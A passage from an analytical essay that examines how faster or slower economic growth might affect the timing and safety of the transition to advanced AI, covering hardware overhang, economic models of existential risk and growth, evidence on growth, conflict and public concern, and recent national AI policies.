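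Households would probably also spend less. One analysis discussed by Econbrowser attributes about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising wealth, which the AI boom helped create. Consumption makes up about two thirds of US output, so if wealth had stayed flat, growth would have been about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall in share prices could reduce growth by more, though lower interest rates and cheaper labour would offset part of the loss.

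A one-percentage-point fall in economic growth could therefore coincide with a delay in AI progress of a year or more if it happened because companies stopped expanding their data centres, while a fall of the same size caused by a slump in farming or housing might barely affect AI developers.

### Why distance from the transition matters

In 2013, Yudkowsky compared deadlines 22 and 42 years away. Small differences in growth add up over such long periods. Suppose, as in Dai's race, that advanced AI needs a fixed total amount of research and that yearly research grows at the same rate as the economy.

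| Years until advanced AI at 3% growth | Extra delay at 2% growth |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 6 months |
| 20 | 1.9 years |
| 40 | 6.7 years |

Over the shorter periods, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the delay, because the gap in yearly research widens over time and the missing research adds up. The five-year delay is still longer than the 12 days in the earlier calculation because research here grows by only 2% or 3% a year, so making up the same shortfall takes longer.

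This model suits a distant transition better than a near one, because AI budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI estimates that once leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, AI investment would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. If investment doubled annually from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Otherwise, AI budgets could eventually grow only as fast as total output, and general growth would again have a large effect on when AI arrives.

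If advanced AI is only a few years away, it will probably arrive at about the same time whatever the economy does, and faster growth will mainly make the world richer by then. Someone who expects this therefore has little reason to value slower general growth as a way to gain time. Yudkowsky's assumption is still reasonable for someone who expects advanced AI in several decades.

### Computing power left unused

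Slowing AI development does not always slow chip production. If factories keep producing chips that researchers cannot yet fully use, the result is a *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power that new software could suddenly put to work. Luke_A_Somers, one of Yudkowsky's commenters, imagined that Charles Babbage had managed to build his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. Programming and work on friendly AI would then have started much earlier, before there was a large stock of powerful hardware.

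Suppose developers stopped training larger models for two years, but the total computing power of the world's chips kept tripling every year. By the end, it would be nine times as large, and a developer that used the same share of it as before could train a model with nine times the compute of its last one. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, that increase would otherwise take about 16 months. The halt would therefore delay a model of that size by only about eight months, and developers would skip the models in between. This assumes that they had the data and methods to use the extra chips immediately.

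A general slowdown leaves less unused hardware than a deliberate pause in training, because companies also build fewer chips and data centres during a slowdown. A sudden bust could still leave some, since large data centres take about two years to build and many started during the boom would open after customers had cut their spending. Telecommunications companies were similarly left with far more optical fibre than they could use after 2001. If data centres were left idle in the same way, a well-funded developer could rent computing power cheaply while the rest of the industry was shrinking.

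Such a stock loses its value fairly quickly. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, new chips will offer about seven times the performance for the same money after five years. The old chips could still contribute to a jump soon after a bust, but would matter much less after a long stagnation.

If developers skipped several steps at once, safety researchers would have had more years to prepare but fewer models to learn from before the most capable ones arrived. Such a jump would most harm research that needs advanced models to work on, such as Chen and colleagues' repairs.

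## Economic models in which richer societies buy more safety

If general economic growth hardly changes when advanced AI arrives, its main effect is to make the world richer by then. Some economists argue that a richer world would be safer, because people spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they become wealthier. In their models, faster growth can lower the total risk of catastrophe even when growth itself creates the danger.

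### Why richer people pay more to survive

An extra unit of consumption is worth less to someone who already has a lot, while death costs that person more because they have a better life to lose. Economists often describe this with the utility function

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−*γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*)

*c* is a person's yearly consumption, in units such that life is barely worth living at *c* = 1. *γ* (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Most studies of how people work and invest put it above 1. With *γ* at 1.5, the formula becomes 2 − 2/√*c*. Suppose people consume 9 units a year today and their descendants consume 36.

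| | Today | Four times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | 9 | 36 |
| Utility of a year of life | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Utility of one more unit of consumption | 0.037 | 0.0046 |
| Value of a year of life, in units of consumption | 36 | 360 |
| The same value, in years of consumption | 4 | 10 |

When income rises fourfold, a year of life becomes ten times as valuable in units of consumption. People today would give up just under 4% of their consumption in every later year to remove a one-off 1% risk of extinction, and their descendants would give up just over 9%. If *γ* were 0.5, the value of a year of life would rise only from 1.3 to 1.7 years of consumption.

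### Aschenbrenner's model

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built this preference into a model of the whole economy, which he released as a working paper the following year. The model's *hazard rate* is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects:

hazard rate = *δ* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

*C* is humanity's total consumption and *H* is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls, arms treaties and laboratory protection. The constant *δ* (delta) sets the overall level of danger. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about *ε* (epsilon) percent, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about *β* (beta) percent. If both grow by 1%, the hazard changes by about *ε* − *β* percent. The chance of surviving in the long run is exp(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the hazard over all future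 years. This chance is above zero only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

Aschenbrenner thought that *ε* was probably larger than *β*. Output and technological danger have both grown enormously over the past century, and the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen. In his formula, these trends can occur together only if consumption raises risk more strongly than safety output lowers it. But this is a broad impression, because he had no good data on safety spending.

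If *ε* is larger than *β* and society always spends the same share on safety, the hazard grows without limit. Aschenbrenner therefore imagined a planner who can move people between jobs. Everyone is either a worker, who makes goods, or a scientist, who finds ideas that make workers more productive, and both kinds of people can work on consumption or safety. The planner wants the best life for a typical person and discounts the future by 2% a year. The best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is

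*βm* / (1 − *εm*)

where *m* is the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future, measured in years of present consumption. With his illustrative values of 0.4 for *ε* and 0.3 for *β*, about 5% of workers are in safety when *m* is 0.16, a third when it is 1, and three quarters when it is 2.

While people are fairly poor, *m* is small, nearly everyone works on consumption, and the hazard rises with the size of the economy. As people get richer, they value the future more, and the planner moves workers, and later scientists, into safety. Eventually, safety output grows so much faster than consumption that the hazard peaks and declines. Aschenbrenner called this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve some economists use to describe how pollution rises early in development and falls later.

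He then simulated the effect of faster growth. With today's hazard set at 0.1% a year, a common benchmark in the literature but not a measured value, the chance of long-run survival was 19.3%. He then doubled population growth from 1% to 2% for thirty years, which speeds up economic growth in the model because more people produce more ideas. The hazard stayed above the baseline for hundreds of years, but it peaked and fell sooner, and the chance of long-run survival rose to 20.8%.

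Faster growth can raise the yearly risk while lowering the total, as a simpler example shows. Suppose technology passes through three stages with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05% before reaching lasting safety. If each stage takes 50 years, the chance of survival is 84%. If growth is twice as fast, each stage takes 25 years and the chance is 92%. People in the faster world face twice the yearly risk between years 25 and 50, but they spend half as long in every stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this case for acceleration counter-intuitive and gives the same explanation, that society accepts more danger each year in return for fewer dangerous years.

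### When growth cannot prevent catastrophe

In Aschenbrenner's model, a growing population makes the economy larger and more dangerous, but it also produces more safety ideas. Suppose each percentage point of population growth adds *R* points to the long-run growth of output per person. Even if almost everyone works on safety, the hazard keeps rising when

(*ε* − *β*) / *β* > *R*

*R* is low when each discovery makes the next one much harder, or when extra scientists mostly get in each other's way. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run, unless people accept falling consumption until life is no longer worth living.

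The left side is one third in his simulation. He considered values of *R* from 0.5 to 2 plausible, and thought recent evidence on diminishing returns to research pointed to the low end. If *R* is 0.5, raising *ε* from 0.4 to just above 0.45 makes catastrophe certain, and nobody can measure *ε* that accurately. Long-run survival is also impossible if *ε* exceeds *β* and *γ* is 1 or less, because people's willingness to pay for safety then grows too slowly.

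These results assume that the exponents are constant, but both could change. Later safety technologies may be more effective than today's, which would raise *β*. A society could also replace dangerous products with safer ones, which would lower *ε* without making anyone poorer. Even perfect measurements of both exponents today could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that catastrophe is certain.

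### What changed in the later versions

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, removed the population and the four kinds of job. In their version, technology improves at a given rate and sets the most that society could consume, *A*. The planner chooses the share *x* that it actually consumes and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

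hazard rate = *δ* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

The exponent *α* (alpha) measures how strongly better technology raises the hazard when the share consumed stays the same, and *β* now measures how strongly consuming a smaller share lowers it. They assume that *β* is larger than *α*, so a society could hold consumption at its present level, put all its gains into safety, and face less risk each year.

Their simulation sets *α* at 1, *β* at 2 and *γ* at 1.5, with technology growing at 2% a year. It starts around 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches a hazard of 0.1% today. Society sacrifices nothing for safety until about 25 years from now, when the hazard peaks. The share consumed then begins to fall, eventually by about 1.2% a year. Technology improves faster than that, so consumption still grows by 0.8% a year in the long run, while the hazard declines by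 0.4% a year.

| | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of growth | Population and research | Technology improving at a given rate |
| What sets the hazard | Total consumption and safety output | Technology and the share consumed |
| Research with steeply falling returns | Can make catastrophe certain | Not in the model |
| Simulated change | 30 years of faster population growth | A sudden ten-year leap in technology |
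| Chance of long-run survival | Rises from 19.3% to 20.8% | Rises from 65% to about 65.7% |

Both versions start from the same hazard today, so the difference between survival figures of 19.3% and 65% comes from modelling choices. The gain from faster growth is small in both. The ten-year leap moves society directly to the wealth and safety policies it would have had ten years later, which removes ten years of danger at a little over 0.1% a year.

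Faster growth can also make people safer before they are any richer, because expecting a better future gives them more reason to protect it now. In the simulation, however, this has no effect until society begins to pay for safety.

The 2024 version also implies that a recession can lower or raise total risk, depending on whether output recovers. Suppose output falls 5% below its trend for two years and then returns to it. If society has not yet begun to pay for safety, the smaller economy is slightly less dangerous in the meantime, and total risk falls by about 0.01 percentage points. If the loss is permanent and growth resumes from the lower level, society takes about two and a half years longer to reach safety, which adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk.

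In a third version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises total risk. This rate is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but increases risk beyond it. The business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took the paper to show that slowing technological progress usually increases the danger. But a passage that 2PM quotes says only that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk, which doesn't tell us whether actual growth is above or below that rate.

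### Danger that depends on speed

So far, the hazard has been a state risk, but the danger from advanced AI may be mostly transition risk. To explore this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend on the speed of technological improvement raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). If policy doesn't respond, doubling the speed multiplies the risk of a given advance by 2^(*ζ*−1).

| *ζ* | Total risk of the same advance at double speed |
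|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower |
| 1 | The same |
| 2 | Twice as high |

One commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth* illustrated the middle case with Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner without making it more likely. Yudkowsky's argument about serial research amounts to the claim that *ζ* is above 1 for AI, because faster progress toward advanced AI leaves less of the safety work done at each step.

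Once society is paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk for *ζ* up to 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), rather than only up to 1, because the planner buys more protection when a year is more dangerous. This limit is 5 with the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, but there society doesn't start paying for safety for about another 25 years. The higher limit also depends on protection that covers many experiments at once, such as monitoring waste water for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that safety equipment is different, since every laboratory needs its own. Tests of AI models are often like the equipment, because each new model has to be tested again.

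### Whether anyone acts like the planner

Both models assume a planner who sees the risk and decides for everyone. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that real institutions probably wouldn't act this way, because people benefit from protection against a global catastrophe whether or not they pay for it. He argued that the planner's choices are a rough guide to what institutions might aim for over centuries, and that an impatient public would accept no more protection than the planner chooses, even from perfect institutions.

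Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Under the utility function above, people at today's income would pay up to about $4 trillion a year, of the world's $100 trillion output, to remove a one-off 1% risk. Nobody knows whether any sum could buy that much safety. Ord's figure also leaves out the cost of regulation and of projects that have other aims as well, but even a thousand times his figure would be only $100 billion.

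Underspending on safety does not by itself reverse the result that faster growth lowers total risk. Suppose governments count only a tenth of the benefits of safety, as a country might if nine tenths of the people at risk lived elsewhere. If nothing else changed, society in the 2024 simulation would start paying for safety about 77 years later, when the hazard was 4.6 times its original peak. Faster growth would still bring that date forward and so reduce total risk.

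The result could reverse if protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast dangerous technology advances. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of this, total risk is finite if the technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, but infinite, making catastrophe certain, if it grows in proportion to time to the power of 1.5. The situation would be similar if a safety movement spread by word of mouth at its own rate.

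Competition is an even greater difficulty. Carl Shulman, who writes about catastrophic risks, argued in the discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth* that if countries could cooperate and understood the risks, they could already have high consumption and very little existential risk. Without cooperation, even rich countries can be driven to spend on war and dangerous technology by fear of falling behind or being conquered. A planner acting for all of humanity would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, but rich countries have built thousands. Wealth can even make an arms race more dangerous, because rivals can spend more on it.

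The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) adds an AI race to a model of growth and risk. If racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually become rich enough to stop, so greater wealth still leads to more safety. But the outcome is often worse than a planner would choose. In a second model, teams trying to develop powerful AI may invest too little in safety. They do better when they trust one another or when one team has a lead large enough to choose the planner's level of safety and still win.

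### Whether the benefits come in time

One commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth* noticed that the paper's graphs cover many centuries, while discussions of AI usually concern the next 20 to 100 years. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, faster growth appears to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. Someone replied that other parameter values could shorten the curve to decades, but agreed that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of faster growth may never come.

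Over a shorter period, the wealth effect is modest. Suppose advanced AI arrives in ten years regardless of economic growth. One extra percentage point of growth a year would make people about 10% richer by then. In the utility example, the value of a year of life would rise from 4 to about 4.3 years of consumption, so the share people would be willing to spend on safety would be about 8% larger. That would help a little if governments and companies acted on this greater willingness to pay.

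The same commenter doubted that the hazard would stay high if growth stopped, because no new dangerous technologies would appear. Another participant answered that most of today's risk probably comes from existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If the risk is now 1% per century, ending growth might lower it only to about 0.8%. Aschenbrenner's warning that stagnation makes catastrophe certain is therefore correct within his model, but the catastrophe could take a very long time to happen. Even at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the next century is about 90%.

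Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an argument for growth that does not assume a planner. If the hazard depends only on technology and never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, so faster growth cannot make it more likely. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero, faster growth brings safety sooner. But people also care when a catastrophe happens, and they show that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when *γ* is below 1. The argument also fails if the speed of growth itself adds to the danger.

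Under most of these objections, it would still be sensible for richer people to give up more consumption for safety, because that conclusion depends on their preferences and not on the hazard formula. The models also show that ordinary economic choices can produce a temporary period of high danger, without relying on many predictions about particular inventions. It is much less certain that faster growth lowers total risk, because that depends on safety keeping up with technology and on *ζ*, which nobody has measured for AI.

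### How much AI risk growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*, the economist Charles Jones instead asked how much extinction risk people should accept for the growth that AI might bring. According to *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, he concluded that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset some of the expected loss of life.

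A simple calculation shows why the answer depends so much on *γ*. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can stop at any time and keep their gains. Suppose also that they value a year of life at six years of consumption.

| | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to stop | After 40 years | After about 4.5 years |
| Consumption by then | 55 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
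| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

When *γ* is 2, extra consumption loses its value so quickly that even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026) also weighs growth from AI against existential risk. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The paper concludes that even a low probability would justify substantial investment in AI safety, and that the world currently invests too little.

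In these studies, AI is the source of both the growth and the danger, so they compare the value of consumption with the value of survival. Someone who cared only about survival would never start the AI in the calculation above, whatever *γ* was. That choice doesn't show how faster growth in farming or housing would affect the odds of a safe transition. In Jones's model, each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk however quickly people make it, so total risk depends on where they stop, not on how fast they get there.

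## How growth and stagnation affect conflict, trust and appetite for risk

Growth might also make the transition to advanced AI safer because people whose lives are improving may become more peaceful, trusting and patient, and societies of such people may handle AI more carefully. Unlike the economic models, this argument doesn't depend on anyone spending money on safety. It assumes that growth changes people in these ways and that the changes carry over to decisions about AI. Most of the evidence is about the first assumption.

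Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general case in *Empowerment and catastrophic risk*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He accepted that faster development brings some dangers closer, such as an engineered pandemic. But he expected it also to bring forward the means of managing them, shortening the time between a danger appearing and an effective response. He thought it might also improve decision-making and mental health worldwide, which would leave fewer people who might contribute to a disaster. In his view, many of the worst dangers were ones nobody had yet imagined, and development would leave people better able to anticipate them and adapt.

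Karnofsky allowed an exception for cases where people identify a risk before the technology exists and have a promising plan for averting it. Slower development could then be safer while they carry out the plan. He knew of no compelling example, and he thought it was usually easier to plan for a danger once it was real and concrete. In 2013, Yudkowsky saw AI as very much such an exception, with a danger he could already describe and a theory to work out in advance.

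In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky asked for a plausible, specific scenario in which faster growth led to a better outcome. He thought weak links were easier to spot in a concrete story than in a general hope. Christiano found this an odd way to reason, but he added some examples to his point that war leads people to run AI systems they should have delayed. In these examples, researchers disagree about which of two approaches is safer and their colleagues listen to the better argument, and policymakers who aren't preoccupied with a crisis fund careful research and help AI developers coordinate.

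Yudkowsky objected that faster growth leaves less time to prepare. He also thought that "jaw-dropping stupidity" played a larger part in history than Christiano allowed for in his forecasts. Another reader asked whether this was hindsight. Christiano's examples show what better decisions would look like, but they don't explain why people in a fast-growing world would make them.

### Why rising living standards might matter

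The economist Benjamin Friedman offered a possible explanation in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006). He cited ample evidence that people judge how well they live by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. He then assumed, without claiming to have evidence, that doing well by one comparison makes people care less about the other, so those who live better than their parents care less about living better than their neighbours. Growth can make everyone better off than they were, though not better off than their neighbours. He therefore expected growing societies to offer more opportunity, tolerate minorities better, treat the poor more generously and strengthen their democracies.

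Friedman's argument is about the pace of growth, whereas Tomasik thought the social benefits of growth depended mainly on how rich a society was. If Friedman is right, a rich country that stops growing puts its values at risk. When income per person grows by 4% a year, people have 2.7 times the income their parents had 25 years earlier, compared with 1.3 times at 1%. The growth also has to reach most people. US output grew by 2.6% a year in the five years to 2004, but the median income fell behind inflation each year, and Friedman feared that intolerance would rise.

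*Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (Friedman 2007) relies mostly on historical evidence. Hostility to immigrants in the United States rose during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s, eased when growth returned, and rose again after two downturns that followed the First World War. Congress reformed the immigration system in 1965, during a long expansion. Friedman acknowledged exceptions, above all the 1930s, when the Depression made American society more open. He suggested that hardship was so widespread that people felt they were all in the same situation. He claimed only a general tendency, so individual cases can't easily refute the theory.

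He also predicted that China would become noticeably more liberal and democratic within his audience's lifetimes if it kept up its rapid growth. Chinese income per person has roughly tripled since then, but in 2018 the country abolished its limit on presidential terms. The prediction could still come true, but nearly two decades of growth have not supported it.

Survey research supports part of Friedman's theory. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains tend to come at the expense of others. Younger Americans were more likely to think so, which the researchers attributed to differences in economic growth during childhood, according to the American Economic Association. They also found that, across dozens of countries, people who had experienced more growth in their first twenty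 years thought in less zero-sum terms. If these attitudes form early in life, faster growth today would mostly affect people who become adults years from now, perhaps after advanced AI has arrived.

The findings of Chinoy and colleagues also give reason to doubt that growth brings all the benefits Friedman lists. People who thought in zero-sum terms favoured tighter limits on immigration, as he would expect, but they also favoured more redistribution and affirmative action. If growth reduced zero-sum thinking, it might therefore make people more welcoming to immigrants but less supportive of government help for the poor.

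People in richer and faster-growing countries trust one another more, but growth may not be the cause. According to the World Economic Forum article *Economic growth*, scholars have tended to conclude that trust helps economies grow. If that fully explains the correlation, growth with some other cause would not make people more trusting.

### Growth and civil war

War can also cause slow growth, because people invest less when they expect fighting. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) therefore used rainfall to isolate changes in growth that conflict had not caused, in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Most farms in these countries depended on rain, so a dry year reduced income, and neither politicians nor rebels could affect the weather. If changes in growth that came from rainfall predicted conflict, growth was probably a cause.

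Miguel and colleagues counted a country as in conflict in any year when fighting between its government and an organised opponent killed at least 25 people. This applied to 27% of their observations. They found that a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. They suggested that militias could recruit more easily when young men lacked work, and that weak states struggled to stop them. To their surprise, the effect was about as large in the region's richer and more democratic countries.

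Ciccone (2011) argued in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* that the result came from measuring rainfall as the change from one year to the next. Rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. If a region gets 1,200 millimetres of rain one year and its usual 1,000 the next, rainfall has fallen by 17% without any drought. A link between falling rainfall and conflict could therefore mean that conflict follows unusually wet years.

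Ciccone showed that this can even reverse the apparent effect. Let *α*₀, *α*₁ and *α*₂ be the effects on conflict of rainfall this year, last year and the year before. If rainfall varies independently from year to year, a study that uses only changes in rainfall will estimate the effect of last year's change as

(*α*₀ + *α*₁ − 2*α*₂) / 3

If more rain always made conflict more likely, with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate would be about −0.07, wrongly suggesting that rain prevents conflict. Using rainfall levels with the original data, Ciccone found that conflict was more common two years after high rainfall and not significantly more common after dry years. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link in either direction.

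Miguel and Satyanath defended the original finding in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* (2010), saying that an earlier draft of Ciccone's paper relied on faulty computer code and outdated conflict data, and that its results failed obvious checks. Ciccone still rejected the finding in the version he published in 2011. Because the two sides disagree about what the same rainfall records show, the estimate of 12 points only weakly supports a general claim that growth prevents war.

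Even if the estimate is right, it measures how temporary shocks affect the risk of conflict. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so a five-point fall was fairly ordinary. The estimate doesn't show whether a century of 1% growth is more violent than a century of 4% growth. According to Miguel and colleagues, the most consistent finding in earlier research was that civil war is more likely to break out in countries with low income per person, which is a finding about the level of income rather than its growth.

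### Rivalry between great powers

Miguel and colleagues left out wars between countries and warned that their method would not work in other regions, where rainfall has little effect on national income. Their explanation also doesn't apply to great powers such as the United States and China, because both can suppress an armed militia and higher unemployment would not make a war between them much easier to start. The African evidence could still matter indirectly, for example if a civil war drew in larger powers.

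Major wars have often followed periods of growth. Germany's economy had grown faster than Britain's for decades before 1914. Japan recovered early from the Depression and was growing quickly when it launched its full-scale invasion of China in 1937, although it had seized Manchuria in 1931, during the slump. Russia's output grew by about 7% a year in the decade before it invaded Georgia in 2008. The United States sent its first ground combat units to Vietnam in 1965, the year Friedman gives as an example of growth making Americans more tolerant.

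Nazi Germany is an example of both stagnation and growth contributing to conflict. The Nazi Party won only 2.8% of the vote in 1928, and Friedman attributes its later success to the Depression. But by the time Germany invaded Poland in 1939, its economy had been growing rapidly for several years, largely because of rearmament, and this recovery gave the Nazis more military resources.

These cases show that a country can grow quickly and still start a war. They don't prove that booms cause wars, since many booms have ended peacefully. In some theories of international relations, wars result from countries growing at different rates, because a rising power may demand more influence and a declining one may want to fight before it falls further behind. On this view, the effect of a slowdown depends on which country slows. Suppose a rising power starts with half the output of the leading one.

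| | Growth of the rising power | Growth of the leading power | Years until it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5% | 2% | 24 |
| Both lose one point | 4% | 1% | 24 |
| Only the rising power slows | 4% | 2% | 36 |
| Only the leading power slows | 5% | 1% | 18 |

If growth slows by one percentage point in both countries, the date when one catches up with the other hardly changes, but a slowdown in only one country can move that date by years in either direction. A later date is not clearly safer, because if the danger lasts for as long as the two countries are close in strength, catching up more slowly could prolong it.

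### Politics after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to about 13%. Government majorities also shrank after crises, and riots, strikes and demonstrations became much more common.

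Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on politics. Funke and colleagues also looked at other severe economic collapses, to check whether financial crises stood out only because they caused deeper recessions. The political effects of those collapses were much weaker. The cause of a slowdown therefore seems to matter more than its size, and a long period of 1% growth without a banking crisis might not produce the political reaction that follows financial crises.

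A collapse in AI investment would not necessarily have the political effects of a banking crisis. Funke and colleagues counted only systemic banking crises, not stock market crashes, so a fall in AI share prices would be comparable only if the losses spread to the banks. The effects also fade. Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism* reports that most political measures are close to their historical average again a decade after a crisis, and only the number of parties in parliament stays higher. But a crisis shortly before the arrival of advanced AI could still leave a government with a small majority when it needed to pass difficult laws.

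### Concern about distant risks

Climate change is like AI risk in that people have to make sacrifices now to avoid uncertain harm that is mostly in the future. In the United States, the share of people who said there was solid evidence that the Earth was warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, during a severe recession. The share who thought climate change was a very serious problem fell from 44% to 35%.

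Other events could explain a national decline like this, so *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010) compares places where unemployment rose by different amounts. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". National news could not account for the difference, because the paper compares states within the same month. In two national surveys, higher state unemployment was associated with less belief in global warming and less support for action against it. In monthly California polls, fewer people named the environment as the state's most important issue where unemployment had risen.

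The Google records cover six years, but a search can reflect curiosity or a school assignment as easily as concern. The national surveys included direct questions about concern, but there were only two, about fifteen months apart. The published version, *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), uses two data sources instead of three and repeats the finding about Google searches.

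Falling concern did not always change policy. Kahn and Kotchen mention a California ballot proposal to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell below 5.5%. In November 2010, with unemployment above 12%, voters rejected it by about 62% to 38%.

A recession could also affect concern about AI differently from concern about climate change. Strict climate rules may seem to threaten jobs, but many people see AI itself as a threat to jobs. If they blamed AI for rising unemployment, a recession could increase support for restricting it. However, they would probably be worried about lost wages, and rules that protect jobs might do little to keep powerful AI systems under human control.

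### Weak growth as a reason to loosen AI rules

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed in 2013 about how slow growth would affect attitudes to technology. One expected people to take more technological risks to restore growth, and to listen less to anyone who urged caution. Another thought it just as likely that a stagnant society would take pessimism about technology seriously while a booming one rushed ahead. A third replied that stagnation was more likely to persuade people that technology had achieved less than they had hoped, which would not make them worry about AI. Official policy in 2025 and 2026 provides a partial test of these guesses.

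The British government openly connected weak growth with its support for AI. The economy grew by only about 1% in 2024. When the government announced its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. One of the plan's fifty recommendations was that regulators should report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven growth. In October 2025, the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products under supervision with some rules temporarily relaxed.

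These measures mostly concern AI use in areas such as health care and planning, where mistakes can do serious harm but are unlikely to end human control. The same action plan recommended continued support for the government's AI Safety Institute, which studies the most capable models. A government may accept more everyday risk for growth without accepting more risk of catastrophe.

In his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, Mario Draghi warned of slow productivity growth and criticised the burden of the bloc's technology rules, including the AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, and the EU has since delayed them. The Commission presented the change as part of a drive for competitiveness, but it also said the technical standards companies needed were not ready,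 which would have been a reason for delay even if the economy had been growing quickly. The delay did not cover the separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

The United States shows that a government can also oppose restraint when growth is strong. Its economy grew by 2.8% in 2024, much faster than Britain's or the EU's. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, described AI as a race for global dominance and told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a federal policy of light regulation. The main reasons given in the speech,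 plan and order are rivalry with other countries, especially China, and the benefits of American leadership.

When growth is weak, politicians can say that strict rules would prevent a recovery, and when it is strong, that the rules would end a boom. Governments may also loosen rules because of lobbying by companies or pressure from allies, and then give growth as the reason. The British and European documents therefore show that weak growth was a useful public argument for looser rules, but not that either government would have kept stricter rules if its economy had been growing faster.

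### Whether faster-growing countries regulate more

If growth made governments more careful, faster-growing countries might have stricter AI rules. A rough comparison of seven large economies shows no such pattern.

| Economy | Growth in 2024 | Approach to AI at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 6.5% | Voluntary guidelines and no general AI law |
| China | 5% | Binding rules for public chatbots, recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content |
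| United States | 2.8% | No general federal law, and federal opposition to many state laws |
| South Korea | 2% | A general AI law, in force from January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | About 1% | Mostly existing regulators, with no general AI law |
| European Union | About 1% | A general AI law, with a proposal to delay some duties |
| Japan | About 0% | A law that promotes AI and sets no penalties |

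India and China both grew quickly, but only China relied on binding rules. The EU and Britain grew at about the same rate and chose very different approaches. The number of rules is also a poor measure of caution about advanced AI. Many of China's rules control what the public can see, so a company could follow them and still build a system that nobody could control.

Following each country over time would test Friedman's theory more fairly, because he expected people to compare their lives with their own past. So far, the EU doesn't fit the theory well. Its member states and parliament agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, after a year in which output grew by less than 1%. The Commission proposed the delay two years later, when growth had recovered to about 1.5%.

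## Different causes of slower growth compared

We used invented numbers to show that two slowdowns of the same size can move the odds of a safe transition in opposite directions. To see whether real slowdowns do this, we compare how each cause affects total growth, the pace of AI, safety research's share of all AI work, and rivalry between states and companies. In the table, an answer is *measured* if it rests on data about the change itself, *argued* if it follows from a model or from evidence about something similar, and *guessed* if it rests on neither.

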